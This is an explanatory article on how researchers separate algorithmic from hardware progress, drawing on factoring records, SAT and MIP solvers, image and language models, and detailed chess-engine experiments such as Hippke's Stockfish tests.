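# Algorithmic Progress Compared with Hardware Progress: The Evidence from Chess, Go, SAT Solving, Linear Programming, Image Classification and Language Models

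## Why compare algorithmic progress with hardware progress?

Computers get better at a task when engineers build machines that carry out more operations per second or per dollar (hardware progress) and when programmers find methods that reach the same answer in fewer operations (algorithmic progress). Researchers have tried to measure the two kinds of progress separately for chess and Go programs, for solvers of logical and industrial planning problems, for image recognition and, more recently, for language models. Much of the interest comes from people who want to forecast artificial intelligence, because the two kinds of progress have different causes and could continue at different speeds.

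Better algorithms and faster hardware have both made it easier to factor large numbers, that is, to find the primes that multiply to give them. In 1977 the inventors of the RSA cipher, which is secure only as long as factoring is hard, published a challenge based on a 129-digit number. Nobody factored it until April 1994, when a team with some 600 volunteers and about 1,600 computers found its two prime factors after months of work. In 2015 the same job took about a day on rented cloud machines and cost about $30.

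The computers of 2015 were much faster and cheaper than those of 1994, but the method had also changed. The 1994 team used the quadratic sieve, and the 2015 calculation used the newer number field sieve. In 1996 another team used the number field sieve on a number one digit longer than the 1994 number. The main stage took an estimated 500 MIPS-years, compared with about 5,000 for the 1994 number. (A MIPS-year is what a machine does in a year at a million instructions per second.) The change of method therefore probably reduced the computation by roughly a factor of ten. The rest of the fall came from faster machines and later refinements to the programs, but the two dates and the $30 bill are not enough to work out how much each contributed.

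In *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020) reported factoring a 240-digit number in about 1,000 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). This was much less computation than earlier records had led them to expect, which they credited to variants of the algorithm and a careful choice of parameters. They estimated that, compared with the previous record from 2009, better algorithms had made this calculation three to four times faster, while better computers had made it only 1.25 to 1.67 times faster.

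### Compute, Moore's Law and price-performance

Compute is the amount of calculation that a program uses. Researchers measure it in units that suit the task, such as hours of processor time, the number of positions a chess program searches, or floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers with a fractional part. Algorithmic progress means getting better results from the same compute, or the same results from less. The term is broad, covering new mathematical ideas such as the number field sieve as well as more efficient code or better settings for an old idea.

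Hardware progress means more computation per second, or per dollar, from better machines. Its best-known description is Moore's Law, which Gordon Moore proposed in 1965 and revised in 1975. In the revised version, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Forecasters usually care less about transistor counts than about price-performance, the amount of computation that a dollar buys. In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, a 2013 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper over four decades. A million is about twenty doublings, so his figure implies one doubling every two years, the same pace as Moore's Law.

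A program can also get more compute because someone spends more money on it. This is neither hardware progress nor algorithmic progress, and a study that overlooks it will attribute the effects of higher spending to better hardware or better algorithms.

Some gains are hard to divide between algorithms and hardware. In September 2026 Eric Lu, of the company Cognition, factored a 260-digit number. He kept the number field sieve as his algorithm but, with the help of AI coding agents, moved the heaviest parts of an existing program onto graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. According to Lu, as reported in Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), this made the main stage about ten times cheaper than in the best publicly known earlier work. That gain is hard to credit to the code or the GPUs alone, because the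 old code could not have used the GPUs and the new code would have had little point without them.

### What the split means for a forecast

Suppose a task costs a thousand times more today than anyone would pay for it. If the price of computation halves every two years and the method stays the same, the task becomes affordable after about ten halvings, or twenty years. The forecaster needs only the price trend to predict this. This is an attractive way to forecast AI because price-performance has a long and fairly regular record. The forecaster estimates how much compute a capable system would need, then uses the trend to predict when that much compute will be affordable.

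If the price of computation and the compute needed for a task both halve every two years, the cost of the task falls fourfold every two years. A thousandfold fall then takes about ten years, instead of the twenty it would take with hardware progress alone. In general, if the price of computation halves every *h* years and the compute required halves every *a* years, the wait for an *F*-fold fall in cost is log₂*F* ÷ (1/*h* + 1/*a*). A forecaster who ignores algorithmic progress will put the date too late, by an amount that depends on how fast algorithms improve compared with hardware.

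Algorithmic progress might depend on hardware progress. Hanson considered the possibility that good ideas for algorithms are plentiful and that programmers can explore more of them as machines get faster. Algorithmic gains would then follow hardware gains and slow down when hardware did. He concluded that, if so, governments should fund hardware research ahead of algorithm research, since the algorithms would come anyway, a little later. He also thought that, on this theory, self-improving algorithms were less likely to make huge gains.

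That last point helps explain why people worried about advanced AI came to care so much about algorithms. A better algorithm can run at once on existing machines, whereas a faster chip needs a factory, and a new factory takes years. If AI systems take over the work of improving algorithms, *a* in the formula above stops being a constant and may shrink as the systems get better at the job. The statistician I. J. Good had proposed a thesis of this kind, the "intelligence explosion", in which a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one again, until the result far exceeded human intelligence. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, argued that the thesis depends on "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further a system improves when it puts more computing power or better algorithms back into its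 own development. As a next step, he wanted each side of the debate to write down its return-on-investment curves, so that it could state formally which assumptions it thought the historical record refuted. He drew on several kinds of historical evidence himself, including chess programs, but nobody had gathered the record of algorithms in one place.

### Grace's survey of 2013

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced AI, published Yudkowsky's report. The same year it published a survey by Katja Grace, a visiting fellow, which was meant to shed light on the same debate, according to MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) reasoned that once the smartest minds are software, their intelligence may improve as fast as people, or the minds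 themselves, can improve the underlying algorithms, so it would help to know how algorithms have improved so far.

She had particular uses in mind for the answer. If algorithms reliably become twice as good every six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take that long too. If progress comes in large jumps, a small group with a lucky insight could pull ahead and perhaps stay there, which is less likely when the gains from an insight arrive slowly. How much rival groups gain from sharing ideas also affects this risk. And if bigger research teams make proportionately faster progress, AI systems that can do research and run in large numbers would speed up their own field considerably.

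Grace ideally wanted to find the relation between inputs and outputs, so that one could ask what happens when the inputs change. She did not propose extrapolating directly from past rates, because superhuman systems would probably be more productive researchers than people, and mature AI would attract far more investment than any of the problems she looked at. She called her survey a collection of first glances. She worked from competition results, rating lists, published records and the developers' own tests, and ran no programs herself. Where a trend mixed algorithmic and hardware progress, she subtracted an approximate allowance for hardware from the total.

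Her six areas were these:

- Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to its variables can make a logical formula true
- game playing, meaning chess and Go
- factoring
- physics simulations
- operations research, chiefly mixed-integer programming (MIP), which looks for the best plan under a set of linear constraints when some of the quantities must be whole numbers
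- machine learning, including speech transcription, translation and computer vision

The headline finding was that gains from algorithmic progress had been roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware progress. Algorithms would then account for about a third of total progress at the low end of that range and half at the high end. In the example of the thousandfold cost, where hardware alone would take twenty years, Grace's range would shorten the wait to between ten years and a little over thirteen.

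Grace judged the range from scattered data and gave no formula for it. Several of her areas fall outside it. In the SAT competitions, solvers improved by 5 to 15 percent a year, less than half the pace of hardware that doubles in speed every two years. Some MIP solvers doubled in speed every year, twice the hardware pace. For chess, Go and the physics simulations, she thought algorithms and hardware contributed about equally, though she called the chess estimates very noisy.

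Grace did not estimate how much of the progress in factoring came from algorithms and how much from hardware. The largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but processor time per record also rose about ten-thousandfold from 1990 on, and the challenges seem to have set no time limit. To separate the two contributions, she would have needed to know how much harder each extra digit should make the job, and she could not settle on a reasonable expectation.

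The physics simulations may not be typical. Grace took them from a 2004 report by David Keyes and colleagues that argued for large-scale scientific simulation, and she suspected that they were chosen because they showed fast progress. In simulations of magnetic fusion, improvements other than hardware had contributed about as much as hardware. For one class of models of magnetic materials, faster computers gave a thousandfold speedup between 1970 and 1995, and theoretical insights and better algorithms gave a further ten-millionfold speedup. Measured in powers of ten, theory and algorithms contributed more than twice as much as hardware in that case.

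### The figure's later life and Grace's own warnings

The 50-to-100-percent figure reached many later readers through AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI that Grace went on to lead. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) gives the figure "with low confidence", reproduces the main findings and charts of the 2013 survey, and adds that AI Impacts had not recently examined the topic carefully. The findings do not cover developments after 2013, and AI Impacts noted that people generally thought machine learning in particular had progressed faster since then. The two sources are therefore a single piece of evidence, which predates nearly all the work on large neural networks.

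Grace cautions that her data measure outputs, such as speeds and ratings, because inputs are much harder to observe. Even when a chess program belongs to one person, an outsider cannot tell how many hours that person spends on it or how many of its ideas came from other programmers. Over short periods, one can assume that effort stays roughly steady and look for other causes of a sudden jump. But her data cannot show how much improvement a year of a capable researcher's time produces, which is the quantity that matters most for the intelligence-explosion debate.

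She also warned that what is easy to measure may improve faster than what people care about, particularly when the measure guides the work. For example, a speech recogniser is easy to score under fixed conditions. The range of conditions in which it works well, weighted by how often people would want to use it in each, is much harder to score and may well improve more slowly. Measured progress would then overstate the progress people care about. The measures probably also miss some progress, because programmers give up some speed to make their code general and easy to maintain.

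In the LessWrong discussion of *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, where MIRI had invited comments, one reader suspected that Grace had chosen her problems largely because data was easy to get, "so as to start under the streetlight". Another reader gave an example from outside her six areas. On one benchmark, the July 2012 version of Chrome ran JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, 134 times faster than the first release of Firefox, from September 2002. Both ran on the same hardware, so the whole gain came from software. A reply objected that much of the gain probably came from the slow work of applying known techniques to a new technology, with few new algorithms.

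The browser comparison is clean because someone could still run the old program on the new machine. Grace likewise recommended obtaining historical programs in her own areas and running them on modern hardware. This would identify the contributions of algorithms and hardware directly, instead of subtracting a guess at one of them from the total.

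## How can a gain be divided between algorithms and hardware?

Even after running old programs on new machines, as Grace recommended, a researcher must still choose how to divide some gains between algorithms and hardware. Part of a gain may depend on having both the new program and the new machine, as it did with Lu's factoring code, and no measurement shows how much of that part is due to each.

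### The interaction term

Researchers usually compare gains on a logarithmic scale, because the gains multiply. If a faster machine makes a calculation ten times quicker and a better algorithm makes it ten times quicker again, the total gain is a hundredfold, and each contributes half on a log scale.

Let P(A, H) be the logarithm of the performance that algorithm A achieves on hardware H, and let the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for old and new. The total gain, P(A₁, H₁) − P(A₀, H₀), is exactly the sum of these terms:

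- the algorithm term, P(A₁, H₀) − P(A₀, H₀), which is what the new algorithm gains on the old hardware
- the hardware term, P(A₀, H₁) − P(A₀, H₀), which is what the old algorithm gains on the new hardware
- the interaction, P(A₁, H₁) − P(A₁, H₀) − P(A₀, H₁) + P(A₀, H₀), which is the part of the gain that appears only when the new algorithm runs on the new hardware

The interaction is zero if the new algorithm brings the same improvement on both machines, but it need not. Suppose an old algorithm takes n³ operations to solve a problem of size n, and a new one takes 100n². In the time available, the old machine can carry out 10⁶ operations and the new machine 10¹². The largest problem that each combination can solve is then as follows:

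| | Old algorithm (n³) | New algorithm (100n²) |
|---|---|---|
| Old machine (10⁶ operations) | 100 | 100 |
| New machine (10¹² operations) | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Between the old algorithm on old hardware and the new algorithm on new hardware, the largest solvable problem grows from 100 to 100,000, or three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Of these, the algorithm term accounts for zero, the hardware term for two and the interaction for one.

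If a researcher credits hardware first, the new machine takes the old algorithm from 100 to 10,000 and the new algorithm then adds another factor of ten, so algorithms get one of the three orders of magnitude. If a researcher credits algorithms first, the new algorithm gives no gain on the old machine, so hardware gets all three. Both researchers have measured correctly. They disagree only about whether to credit algorithms or hardware with the interaction, which is the tenfold gain that requires both the new algorithm and the new machine.

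Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, faced this problem when they divided progress in image recognition among algorithms, compute and training data. They averaged the results over all six possible orders of the three factors, which gives the Shapley value from game theory. In the example above, this average gives algorithms half an order of magnitude, a sixth of the total. The method treats all the factors alike, and the shares always add up to the whole gain. But it divides the interaction between factors by convention, so a factor's share does not predict the gain from improving that factor alone. In the example, improving only the algorithm would have produced no gain.

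Such interactions are plausible in practice. Erdil and Besiroglu explained that an algorithm with a large overhead can perform worse than its rivals on small problems and better on large ones, so there may be little reason to use it until computers can handle the large ones. They cited an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which a miniature Vision Transformer, a modern design for recognising images, performed badly when given no more compute than a network from 1989 had used.

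### The reference level

The table above measures progress by the largest problem a program can solve. Progress can also be measured by how much faster a program solves a fixed problem. The split then doesn't depend on whether the algorithm or the hardware is credited first, at least if a faster machine speeds up both algorithms equally, because the new algorithm saves the same fraction of the operations on either machine. But the split does depend on the size of the problem, n, because the new algorithm is faster by a factor of n³ ÷ 100n², or n/100, while the hardware is a million times faster at every size.

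| Problem size | Speedup from the algorithm | Speedup from the hardware | Algorithmic share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 25% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 33% |

For a problem of size 10, the new algorithm is ten times slower than the old one. The reference level is the performance level, problem size or compute budget at which a researcher compares old and new algorithms. Two careful studies of the same programs can report different algorithmic shares simply because they chose different reference levels.

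The choice of baseline algorithm can even create apparent algorithmic progress when the algorithms haven't changed. Suppose compute budgets grow a hundredfold every decade and programmers keep using the 100n² algorithm throughout. The n³ algorithm would need more compute to solve the largest problem the 100n² algorithm can solve within the budget, and the ratio between the two grows tenfold each decade. This looks like exponential algorithmic progress if the n³ algorithm is the baseline, but like no progress if the 100n² algorithm is.

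Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, argued that something similar has happened with language models. They compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level. The transformer's saving therefore depends on scale, but the models were small, so the experiment does not show how large the saving becomes in the biggest systems.

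### Christiano's three factors

In a 2021 forum post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano divided the progress of chess programs into three factors: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. These factors correspond closely to the algorithm term, the hardware term and the interaction. He thought public information made it easy to separate better software from bigger computers, but not to measure how much the adaptation contributed.

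Christiano cared about the distinction because he wanted to know what would happen if investment in software research rose enormously. If most past gains came from adapting programs to larger machines, software research without larger machines might achieve much less than the historical record suggests.

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) proposed two matches to separate better software from adaptation to bigger computers. In the first, the old program runs on the hardware of its own time, and the experimenter finds how little compute the new program needs to beat it. This measures better software alone, on the task the old program was designed for. In the second, the new program runs on new hardware, and the experimenter finds how much compute the old program needs to beat it. This measures better software and adaptation together.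 In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new program could win with 1 percent of the old hardware, while the old program would need 10,000 times the new hardware. Software would have improved a hundredfold by the first measure and ten-thousandfold by the second. He expected the usual estimates of software progress to fall between the two, depending on the machine used for testing.

The cubic and quadratic algorithms of the earlier example are an extreme case, because all of the algorithmic gain is adaptation. On the old machine the new algorithm needs as much compute as the old one, so there is no absolute improvement. On the new machine the new algorithm can solve a problem of size 100,000. The old algorithm would need 10¹⁵ operations for that problem, a thousand times more than the new machine can carry out in the time available.

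Christiano noted that programmers may have stopped writing chess programs for tiny computers, in which case the match on old hardware would understate what they could have achieved. He wanted to use whichever modern program worked best on a very small machine, with as much memory as the old machine had. He also preferred to leave out opening books, tables of solved endgames and learned rules of thumb if programmers had used a lot of compute to produce them, because part of what looked like better software would then be the product of better hardware. He offered up to $10,000 for a convincing version of the test, and another forum member turned out to have already run about half of it.

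### The choice of metric

Chess strength is usually measured by Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two players' ratings corresponds to the score one can expect against the other. If programmers double a chess program's speed every two years, the time it needs for a given search falls exponentially, but its Elo rating may rise by only the same number of points every two years. As Grace noted, progress that is slowing by one measure is always speeding up by some other, so a claim that algorithms are accelerating means little without the units.

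The gain from each doubling of compute is not constant either. In the discussion under Christiano's post, a commenter who was running benchmarks put it at about 300 Elo points for programs with very little compute, about 70 in the range where programs usually operate, and about 30 after roughly ten more doublings. Diminishing returns can make the interaction negative. Suppose a faster machine alone would add 100 points and a faster algorithm alone would also add 100, but the two together add only 170, an interaction of −30. Whichever the researcher credits first then gets 100 points, and the other gets 70. In the worked example, the interaction was positive, and algorithms got no share of the gain when they were credited first.

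The choice of metric sometimes has little effect on the division. When Erdil and Besiroglu recalculated their shares for image recognition using the log-odds of a correct answer instead of accuracy, the share they assigned to algorithms changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. Their choice of which systems to compare had a much larger effect.

### Five methods

The simplest method is to subtract an estimate of hardware's contribution from the total improvement, as Grace did for chess and Go. This requires a record of results over time, a rate of hardware growth and an estimate of how much each doubling of computing power improves results. The remainder, including any error in the estimates, counts as algorithmic progress. The interaction between hardware and algorithms also counts as algorithmic progress if the effect of a doubling was estimated from tests on old programs, but as hardware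 progress if it was estimated from tests on new ones.

The subtraction can go badly wrong, as it did in chess. In 1991, Levy and Newborn estimated that a program could search one move deeper if it ran six times faster, and that each extra level of search added about 200 Elo points. As support, they showed that the best programs had gained about 200 points for every level that hardware added between 1978 and 1989. Grace pointed out that this would leave almost no room for gains from better software over those eleven years, which she found implausible. The 200-point figure had come from experiments with weaker programs, and the gain per level was known to shrink as programs got stronger.

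A cleaner method is to run successive versions of a program on one machine, so that nobody has to estimate the hardware's contribution. This requires old versions that still run and a fixed set of problems. Grace drew on such a test of versions of CPLEX, a commercial solver for mixed-integer programming, released between 1991 and 2007. But if the machine is a modern one, the measured gain is the algorithm term plus the interaction, and it may be larger than the gain on an old machine. In the worked example, the measured gain from algorithms is one order of magnitude on the new machine and zero on the old one.

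Time limits can distort such tests in the other direction. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) examined solver tests with a limit of 30,000 seconds per problem. If an old solver would have needed 300,000 seconds, the testers recorded 30,000, so a new solver that finished in 300 seconds looked a hundred times faster when it was a thousand times faster. The person who ran the tests was also chief executive of a company that sold one of the solvers, and so had a reason to want the gains to look large.

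Hernandez and Brown counted the floating-point operations that later networks needed in training to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Because they counted operations instead of hours, the speed of the machine did not affect the result and they did not need old hardware. The method requires a reliable count of the operations and a level of performance that both old and new programs can reach.

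The division depends heavily on which target the researcher chooses. Erdil and Besiroglu used a statistical model to estimate that the compute needed to classify 60 percent of the images correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88 percent halved about every three weeks. Algorithms get little credit when the target is easy, because old methods can reach it with a little more compute. A hard target may be so far beyond the old methods that almost any improvement looks algorithmic.

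The measured gain also depends on small decisions by the developers of the old program. AlexNet's training made 90 passes through the images, although 62 would have brought it within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy. Had it stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have found a 30-fold saving instead of the 44-fold saving they reported. Counting operations also leaves out software that helps a chip carry out the same operations faster, such as the tuned libraries that manufacturers supply for their GPUs, although this software is arguably algorithmic progress too.

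The time-leap test compares new programs on old machines with old programs on new machines. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran one with solvers and computers about twenty years apart, and the two pairings performed similarly. The test shows whether the algorithm term or the hardware term is larger, but it does not measure the interaction. In the worked example, the new algorithm on the old machine solves problems up to size 100, and the old algorithm on the new machine solves them up to 10,000. The hardware term is clearly larger, but neither run shows the extra factor of ten from using both. Measuring that factor requires also running the old program on the old machine and the new program on the new one. A commenter on Christiano's post suggested this four-way comparison for chess, with programs and personal computers from 1997 and 2021.

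The test is laborious because it requires working copies of everything. The source code of one successful solver seemed to have disappeared, and Fichte and colleagues could not get the surviving copy of another to run on a modern system. They also had to avoid the largest modern problems, which the 1999 computer could not handle. Any time-leap test is limited to problems small enough for the old machine, and new algorithms may have the least advantage on those problems.

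When researchers have data on many systems but cannot rerun them, they can fit an equation. In its simplest form it is

log(performance) = *a* + *b* × log(compute) + *c* × year

where *b* measures how much performance improves with compute, and *c* measures how much it improves each year when compute stays the same. The researcher interprets *c* as algorithmic progress. A year of it is worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(*c*/*b*), so it has the same effect as a doubling of compute every (*b*/*c*) × ln 2 years. If *b* and *c* are equal, that is about every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu used a more elaborate version, with training data as a separate input, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, adapted the approach to text.

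A regression needs the compute, the date and a comparable score for many systems, and even then it may not be able to separate algorithmic progress from hardware progress. As Ho and colleagues acknowledged, developers tended to introduce better algorithms and larger training runs at the same time, so the data contain many old methods with little compute and many new methods with a lot. The data contain few old methods with a lot of compute or new methods with little, which are the combinations a time-leap test would supply. The regression has to estimate results for these combinations, and the simple version does so by assuming that a year of algorithmic progress is worth the same multiple of compute at every scale.

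The equation also assumes that all systems from the same year used equally good algorithms. Some laboratories have better methods than others, and one of the researchers behind the language-model study called the assumption clearly false in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The economist Parker Whitfill had argued that the assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

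Controlled experiments can supply the missing combinations, but they are expensive at the scale of modern systems. Gundlach and colleagues trained old and new designs themselves, using at most about 10¹⁸ operations per run. To estimate the gains at the scale of large models in 2023, they had to extrapolate over roughly five more orders of magnitude, a step the newsletter's author called heroic.

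## How much of the progress of chess engines came from better programs?

In chess, anyone with a home computer can run controlled experiments of this kind, because many old chess programs, or engines, still work and two of them can play hundreds of games overnight. *PAWN (2026)*, a study of the values that neural networks give to chess pieces, estimates the rating of the first version of the free engine Stockfish, from 2008, at 2,747 Elo and that of Stockfish 18, from 2026, at 3,692. With a lead of 945 points, the newer version should score more than 99% in a match against the older one.

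Better programs account for between about a third and nearly all of the progress, depending on the experiment. Much of the disagreement arises because the experimenters compared engines at different levels of play.

### How an engine chooses a move

To choose a move, a chess engine examines its own legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on, which together form a tree of positions. It cannot follow the tree to the end of the game, so it stops after some number of levels and gives each position there a score, called the evaluation. It then works back up the tree, assuming that each side always chooses its best move, and plays the move with the best guaranteed score.

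A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so each extra level of a full search multiplies the work by about 35. Alpha-beta search avoids most of this work without changing the answer. Suppose the engine has found that one move keeps the game even. If it then finds that a second move lets the opponent win a piece, it can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other replies. If the engine examines moves in the best possible order, each extra level multiplies the work by only about six, the square root of 35. This fits Levy and Newborn's estimate that a program needs a sixfold speedup to search one level deeper.

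Programmers have since found ways to skip many more moves, at a small risk of missing a good one. Laskos, in *Some fun with Komodo 8*, compared Komodo 8, from 2014, with Shredder 6, from 2002. To search ten levels deep, Komodo examined 64,039 positions on average and Shredder 2,334,303. Each level multiplied the number of positions by about 3.0 for Komodo and 4.3 for Shredder. The two programs played about equally well at that depth. Shredder also took about twice as long over each position, so it needed roughly 80 times as much time to match Komodo's play.

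For decades programmers wrote the evaluation by hand, giving points for material, king safety and other features. According to *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025), the programmers' chess knowledge eventually limited an engine's strength. Since 2020 Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small neural network, while keeping the alpha-beta search.

### What a doubling of compute is worth

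If one player's Elo rating is *d* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 100 points gives about 64 percent and a lead of 400 gives about 91 percent.

In the late 1970s the computer scientist Ken Thompson used this scale to measure how much speed improved play. He made BELLE, a chess machine he had built, play against itself, with one side searching one level deeper than the other. In twenty games, the three-level version scored 4 points against the four-level version, a gap of about 240 Elo. The four-level version scored 5½ against the five-level version, a gap of about 170. Twenty games is a small sample, and one more win for the three-level version would have cut the first gap to about 190.

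Thompson then played versions that searched four to nine levels deep against one another. According to Grace, he found that each extra level added about 200 points, the gain Levy and Newborn also reported, but only between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000. If each extra level takes six times the compute, 200 points per level is about 77 points per doubling of compute.

Later experimenters could test a much wider range. In one test of Houdini 3, a leading engine of 2013, the engine played against a copy of itself that searched half as many positions per move. Every other step of the ladder is shown here:

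| Positions per move | Elo gain from the doubling |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 237 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 179 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 |
| 512,000 to 1,024,000 | 115 |
| 2,048,000 to 4,096,000 | 79 |

Houdini gained 1,920 points over all eleven doublings, 1,207 of them in the first five and 557 in the last five. A rule such as "70 points per doubling" therefore holds only over a narrow range of speeds.

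Where the rule holds, the odds of winning grow as a power of compute, because a fixed Elo gain per doubling multiplies them by a fixed factor (*Two AI Metrics Diverged*, 2026). For a gain of 70 points the factor is 10^(70/400), or about 1.5, so the odds grow roughly as compute to the power 0.58. On the Houdini ladder, the factor fell from 5.7 for the first doubling to 1.6 for the last.

The measured gain also depends on the opponents and the openings. Ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which has tested engines since the 1980s, suggested a gain of only 35 Elo points per doubling of speed, while others had found 50 or 80. Nerici (2003), in *SSDF figures suggest 35 Elo per doubling of speed*, thought the difference might be partly due to Thompson's use of self-play, which probably exaggerates the benefit of searching deeper.

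The strongest engines make so few mistakes that most of their games end in draws, so faster hardware can improve their results only slightly. In *The future of computer chess*, a thread on the forum TalkChess, Kominek (2025) estimated a ceiling of about 4,000 Elo for games from the starting positions he used. He thought 4,500 might be reasonable with deliberately unbalanced openings, which produce fewer draws. In February 2025 Stefan Pohl, who runs a rating list based on such openings, found that even Torch 3, one of the strongest engines, gained 20 points from 30 percent more thinking time, or about 53 points per doubling.

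### Grace's estimate

Grace found that the best chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades. If computers double in speed every two years and each doubling is worth 50 to 60 points, hardware accounts for 25 to 30 points a year, half or a little more of the gain. With BELLE's 77 points per doubling, it would account for nearly 40. The estimate of 25 to 30 points fits her judgement that hardware and software contributed about equally.

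One of her clues came from 2008, when the Swedish association moved some of its tests to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system instead of a 32-bit one. The average rating rose by 120 points. Using another rating list, Grace attributed 30 to 60 points to each doubling of the number of cores and about 30 to the 64-bit system. That left at most about 30 points for the doubling of processor speed, whereas chess forum users generally assumed 60.

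To measure progress in software, Grace compared two versions of an engine called Rybka on equivalent hardware. Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006, was rated 2,892, and Rybka 4.1 was rated 3,102. (Grace gave the difference as 204 points, but these ratings differ by 210.) Another engine, Komodo, was 256 points ahead of the older Rybka. These gains can't have come from faster machines. But nearly all of the progress since 2006 had come in one jump in 2008, so she didn't want to generalise from the recent rate to the longer term.

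### Stockfish on the computers of the 1990s

Hippke, a forum member, had already run about half of Christiano's proposed chess test. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke asked how early a modern engine could have matched Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue in 1997. A hardware overhang exists when computers are already fast enough for a task but nobody has yet written a good enough program.

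Hippke used Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine with a handwritten evaluation, and limited how many positions it could search, to imitate a slower computer. The slowed engine played against other versions of itself and older engines of known strength. Hippke then used old benchmarks to convert its search speed into millions of instructions per second (MIPS), and from there into the year when a computer of that speed was available.

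Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400 at the speed of a 2019 computer. At 68 million instructions per second (MIPS), its rating fell to 2,850, Kasparov's level. Intel's 100 MHz 486 processor, introduced in 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS. With a modern program, an ordinary desktop computer could have played at Kasparov's level three years before Deep Blue beat him with 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips.

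Hippke revised this date in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021). Hippke looked up how many positions per second Stockfish itself had searched on old processors, which avoided the conversion through MIPS. Stockfish searched about 6,200 positions per second on a Pentium from 1995, for example, and about 127,000 on a Pentium III from 1999. On this calibration, Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level on hardware from 1997 rather than 1994. Real PC engines did not reach it until about 2006, so better software was worth roughly ten years of hardware progress. Hippke considered the new figure closer to reality.

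Both experiments kept memory constant instead of cutting it to what a 1990s computer had. Hippke thought memory made little difference, but Christiano listed it among his concerns. An error in the other direction is also possible, because Stockfish's code suits modern processors. Hippke thought running it unchanged on an old one might make it a few times slower than necessary.

The comparison with Kasparov is rougher than the comparison between engines. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate* (2026), a study of chess engines written by AI agents, points out that an Elo rating is meaningful only within the group of players who produced it. Kasparov earned his 2,850 against people, while engines' ratings come mostly from games against other engines. A 100-point mismatch between the two scales would shift the date by a few years.

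### An old Stockfish on a new computer

Hippke next ran the other half of Christiano's test, an old engine on modern hardware. Both had wanted to use Fritz, a famous engine of the 1990s, but versions from before 2001 could not communicate with modern testing software. Hippke instead used Rebel 6, from a series that had ranked among the strongest engines of its time. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke reported that Stockfish won all 1,000 games. Rebel was therefore much weaker, but a result this one-sided can't be used to measure the gap.

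Hippke therefore compared a closer pair of engines, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute (uncertainty range 30 to 35) to play as well as Stockfish 13. Hardware improved about eightfold over the same eight years, from about 10 million positions searched per second on a good desktop processor in 2013 to 78 million in 2021.

Stockfish 3 gained 189 Elo points when given eight times the compute. Hippke compared this gain with two measurements of the gap between the versions. On the Computer Chess Rating List (CCRL), a public list that tests many engines, the gap was 379 points, so the gain from compute was half of it. In the Stockfish team's own tests, where new versions play old ones, the gap was 631 points, so the gain was 30 percent of it. Hippke concluded that compute explained 30 to 50 percent of the progress and algorithms 50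 to 70 percent. The range comes almost entirely from the choice of measurement, and self-play makes the second gap look larger.

These percentages probably give hardware too much credit. The Stockfish team compares its versions at equal speed, so the 631 points already exclude any gain from hardware. The total gain would then be 631 + 189, or 820 points, of which hardware supplied 23 percent. If the CCRL ratings also compare the two engines at equal speed, the total is 568 points and hardware's share is a third. The compute figures give a similar share without any rating list. Hardware's eightfold gain is three doublings and software's 32-fold gain is five, so hardware supplied three of the eight doublings, or 38 percent.

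All of Hippke's games were blitz games of 30 seconds or less. Hippke expected the results to hold at longer time limits but did not test this, which matters because doubling the computing power helps less when the engines already have plenty of time. Opening books and tables of solved endgames seemed to have minor effects, with the tables worth perhaps 50 points.

### Christiano's 1995 comparison

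Christiano used Hippke's data to go back further. He compared Stockfish 8 with the version of Fritz that won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995, deliberately choosing a version of Stockfish without a neural network. He estimated that modern algorithms would have won that championship with about 50 times less compute than the winner used, and that modern hardware would have made the same win possible for far less than a thousandth of the money.

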